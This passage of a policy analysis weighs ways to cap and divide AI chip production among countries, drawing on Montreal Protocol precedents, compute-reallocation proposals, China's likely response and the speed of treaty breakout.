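| Equal amounts | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Leader and rival fixed at 2 to 1, others by past share | 2,040 | 1,020 | 180 | 360 |

Dividing the cap by past shares favors countries that bought early, and it is the easiest rule for the leader to accept. Dividing by population does the most for large, poorer countries, but the populous importer would need about 1.6 gigawatts of new electricity supply every year to run its allowance, assuming one kilowatt per H100. If it couldn't build that quickly, it would gain only by selling part of its quota.

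Dividing chips equally among countries helps small countries most. With 190 countries, each would get about 19,000 chips, so the largest AI developers would never agree. Equal limits are more workable among companies. American officials considered limiting each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*. That was less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted, so the limit would have favored smaller buyers.

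A fixed ratio appeals to rivals who care more about their relative position than about the total amount of compute. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that Washington could aim for a fixed, favorable lead in computing power instead of the largest possible one, and tie the quality of exported chips to what China makes itself. But if the ratio applies to yearly quotas, the countries' stocks take a long time to reach it. In the invented case, the leader starts with 14 million and the rival with 3 million, a ratio of 4.7 to 1. After five years of quotas at 2 to 1, with each country retiring half its original stock, the ratio would still be 2.6 to 1.

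The rivals also have to agree on what to count. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent computing suitable for frontier work equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, a third of all such computing they use. If a ratio allowed China 2 million, counting the rented chips would leave it 800,000 at home.

Governments could also auction the quota. The chips would go to the companies that expect to earn the most from them, probably the large American cloud companies, and governments would argue over how to divide the revenue instead of the quota. Allocating the quota for free and letting countries trade it would have a similar effect, except that countries with spare quota would receive the payments. Either method could undo a fixed ratio between the leader and its rival unless the agreement barred both from buying more than their share.

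### Makers and importers

None of these rules determines who makes the chips. Dividing production by past shares would give nearly all of it to the plants in Taiwan that package chips for American designers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories and still puts its output at 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If the two companies divided the 3.6 million H100-equivalents a year in proportion to their 2025 output, Huawei could make about 171,000. With a 2027 baseline it could make only about 71,000, even though it is forecast to make five times as many chips that year as in 2025. China would therefore want an earlier baseline than Nvidia would.

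A cap may also make chip companies richer. Suppose, with invented figures, that makers would have sold 6 million H100-equivalents at a profit of $5,000 each, or $30 billion. If a cap of 3.6 million raised the profit to $15,000 each, they would earn $54 billion from fewer chips. Critics who expect a production cap to work like a cartel are right about this risk. Who gets the extra profit depends on who holds the permits. If makers get them free, they keep it. If importers hold them and can choose among several makers, they can bargain for part of it. If governments auction the permits, the extra profit goes to them. The United States faced the same problem with CFCs, because the EPA gave permits free to existing producers and importers. Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, which recovered some of the windfall.

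### What the ozone treaty offers

The Montreal Protocol set each developed country's CFC limits as percentages of what it had made and consumed in 1986. That year had ended before negotiators finished the treaty in September 1987, so no country could raise its baseline by making more. But the treaty let some countries add the output of factories already under construction, which mainly benefited the Soviet Union. Under a cap on chip output, countries with unfinished chip plants would ask for the same allowance.

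Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person could delay the limits for ten years. Their baseline was their average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. The Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the same test for production in *Adjustments to Annex A of The Montreal Protocol* (1997). Under that test, a country of 100 million people could have a baseline of at most 30,000 tonnes. If it had made 40,000 tonnes a year, its baseline would be 30,000, but if it had made 10,000, its baseline would be 10,000. The formula combines two of the rules above, with past output setting the share and population setting a maximum. The maximum mattered because the baseline years came long after the treaty, so a country could still expand to get a bigger allowance.

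These terms would be riskier for chips. If a country doubled its computing power every year of a ten-year delay, it would end with about 1,000 times as much. The chips would also keep working after the limits began, whereas most of the gas in spray cans escapes soon after use.

Limits based on past shares are also harder to defend for chips than for CFCs. Every country's CFC limit was heading toward zero, so an unfair baseline was a temporary grievance. A chip cap has no such end point, so a country that accepts 5 percent of the world's computing power may be stuck with it for decades. A country short of AI chips also has no substitute comparable to the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

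The treaty also lets one party transfer part of its production limit to another for one or more years, as long as their combined output stays within their combined limits and both notify the Secretariat. The original text allowed this only for smaller producers, so that companies could close inefficient plants, and a 1990 amendment opened it to all parties. Transfers of chip quotas would help inspectors by concentrating output in fewer factories, but they would also concentrate the ability to break out of the agreement. If a country borrows another's quota for a year and keeps the 100,000 chips it makes, it still has them after the loan ends, so the transfer must not raise its ceiling on installed stock.

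### Would China accept a share?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides. If their assumption is right, past shares are useless as a basis for negotiation, and an agreed ratio works only if it narrows over time.

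China's reaction to the first calls for a slowdown supports the premise. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed pacing AI development while tightening export controls. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times. The piece argues that China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a ceiling now would constrain China just as its advantages were becoming clear.

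A threat over chips is less certain to move Beijing. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports TrendForce's projection that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. But part of that fall reflects Beijing's own limits on imports, and Chinese developers still depend heavily on rented American chips. Washington has also used some of its leverage by restricting those rentals in its November rule without asking for anything in return. A threat leads to a deal only if the other side believes that signing would end the restrictions.

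Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead a coalition because both governments would fear the technology. They estimate that a Chinese company might catch up within six months if America paused alone, and that someone else might catch up within a couple of years if only the two countries paused. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under threat of sanctions. The draft agreement has less need than most for a rule that divides chips among countries, because its limit on training is the same however many chips a country has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up America's lead.

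Skeptics doubt that Beijing would keep such a promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and abide by robust AI safety commitments as low. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments explore the idea anyway, starting with how to define urgent safety concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) lists the planned topics in November as safety protocols, standards for testing models and an emergency channel, none of which would cap chips, and reports that earlier talks had produced little.

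### Capping a share of use instead

An alternative to dividing up chips is to let AI companies keep all of them but limit how much of their computing goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job, weight its hours by chip type, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, reallocation cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent.

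Larsen and Dean, of the AI Futures Project, roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal and want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had earlier suggested minimums instead, with at least 70 percent of a company's computing going to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that it would have to publish. Auditors would then not need to judge what counts as safety research, because a company gains little from advances that its competitors can read.

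A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research can set the same percentage for every company, so nobody has to agree on national quotas, and the companies keep earning money from their chips. But the cap allows more capabilities research as a company's total computing power grows. A company that cut the share from 64 percent to 15 percent would be back at its old level of research once its computing power had grown 4.3-fold, which would take about two years if that power doubled every year. A share cap therefore works best together with a limit on new chips.

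ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on American companies alone would shrink the American lead over China but probably not eliminate it, though critics of such limits expect China to take the lead. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, enough for a lead of about 13 months. Copying from American models reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

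A simple extrapolation is less reassuring. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American computing power would set American companies back a little over three months. A cut from 64 to 15 percent is about two halvings, or seven months, which would leave a lead of six months before accounting for copying and almost none after. This assumes that Chinese companies would learn as much from slower American ones as they do now. They would probably learn less, because there would be fewer new models to copy, but ChinaTalk's conclusion depends heavily on that.

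Another objection is that limits speed up Chinese self-reliance. The Asia Society's introduction to Triolo's essay, *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, lists this among the risks of very broad controls, and Triolo himself wants thresholds that adapt to the industry. The objection is strong against import quotas, which leave China free to build its own chips, but weaker against a production cap that also covers Chinese factories. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

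### Breakout

Breakout means leaving an agreement, or secretly breaking it, and quickly gaining far more usable computing power than the cap allowed. It can happen in several ways, and the accounts give much more warning of some than of others.

| Method | Time until the computing is usable | Warning from the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Switch installed chips to forbidden training | Hours | None, because no chip moves |
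| Install chips from storage | Weeks | The number in storage, but not when someone will use them |
| Package stored dies and memory | Weeks | Stocks of parts above normal needs, perhaps years ahead |
| Run factories at full capacity | Four months or more | A rise in wafers started and memory ordered, about three months ahead |

Using installed chips is the fastest way to exceed a training limit. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed could pass the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in less than two and a half days. A cap on production can't prevent this, and a lower ceiling on stock only slows it down.

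Factories are slower but add more. Suppose one country makes all the chips in the invented case. Its plants could make 12 million H100-equivalents a year, but the agreement allows only 3.6 million. The country has three months' supply of stored parts, enough for 900,000, and unfinished wafers for another 900,000. If it leaves the agreement, it can finish those 1.8 million within about four months. After that, it can make a million a month from new wafers, provided that memory and packaging keep up. It would add 9.8 million in the first year, almost three times its old quota.

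Other countries would have advance notice of a rise in chip output only if reports were frequent. The Montreal Protocol gives its members nine months after the end of each year to file their figures. Under the same deadline, a chip factory's increase in output in January 2030 might not be reported until September 2031. Monthly reports of wafers started would give about three months' notice before the first extra chips were finished.

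Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues against letting the stock grow during a pause. Plan A would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but let computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040, so even monthly accounts would be far too slow.

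To deter violations, Plan A would put each side's data centers where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, partly because of how the plan divides the chips. In 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power and China 20 percent. Each country could also keep chips in cold storage, where the shares would match those before the deal, 80 percent and 8 percent. If both sides destroyed the other's data centers, China would go from roughly half of America's computing power to a tenth, so it would have the most to lose from punishing an American violation.

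Forethought leans toward holding hardware steady at first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later more easily than they could destroy them. It is unsure because software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than small ones without it. Freezing the total also makes it harder to divide among countries. The United States could go from 80 percent to 35 percent of a growing total without giving up any chips, but under a frozen total it would have to give up more than half of what it has.

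Negotiators who allow production to continue can add a second margin, to cover breakout, by lowering the quota. If the other members would need six months to respond, the country in the example could add 3.8 million H100-equivalents in that time. Subtracting that from the permitted declared stock of 28 million leaves 24.2 million, which lowers the yearly quota from 3.6 million to about 2.8 million.
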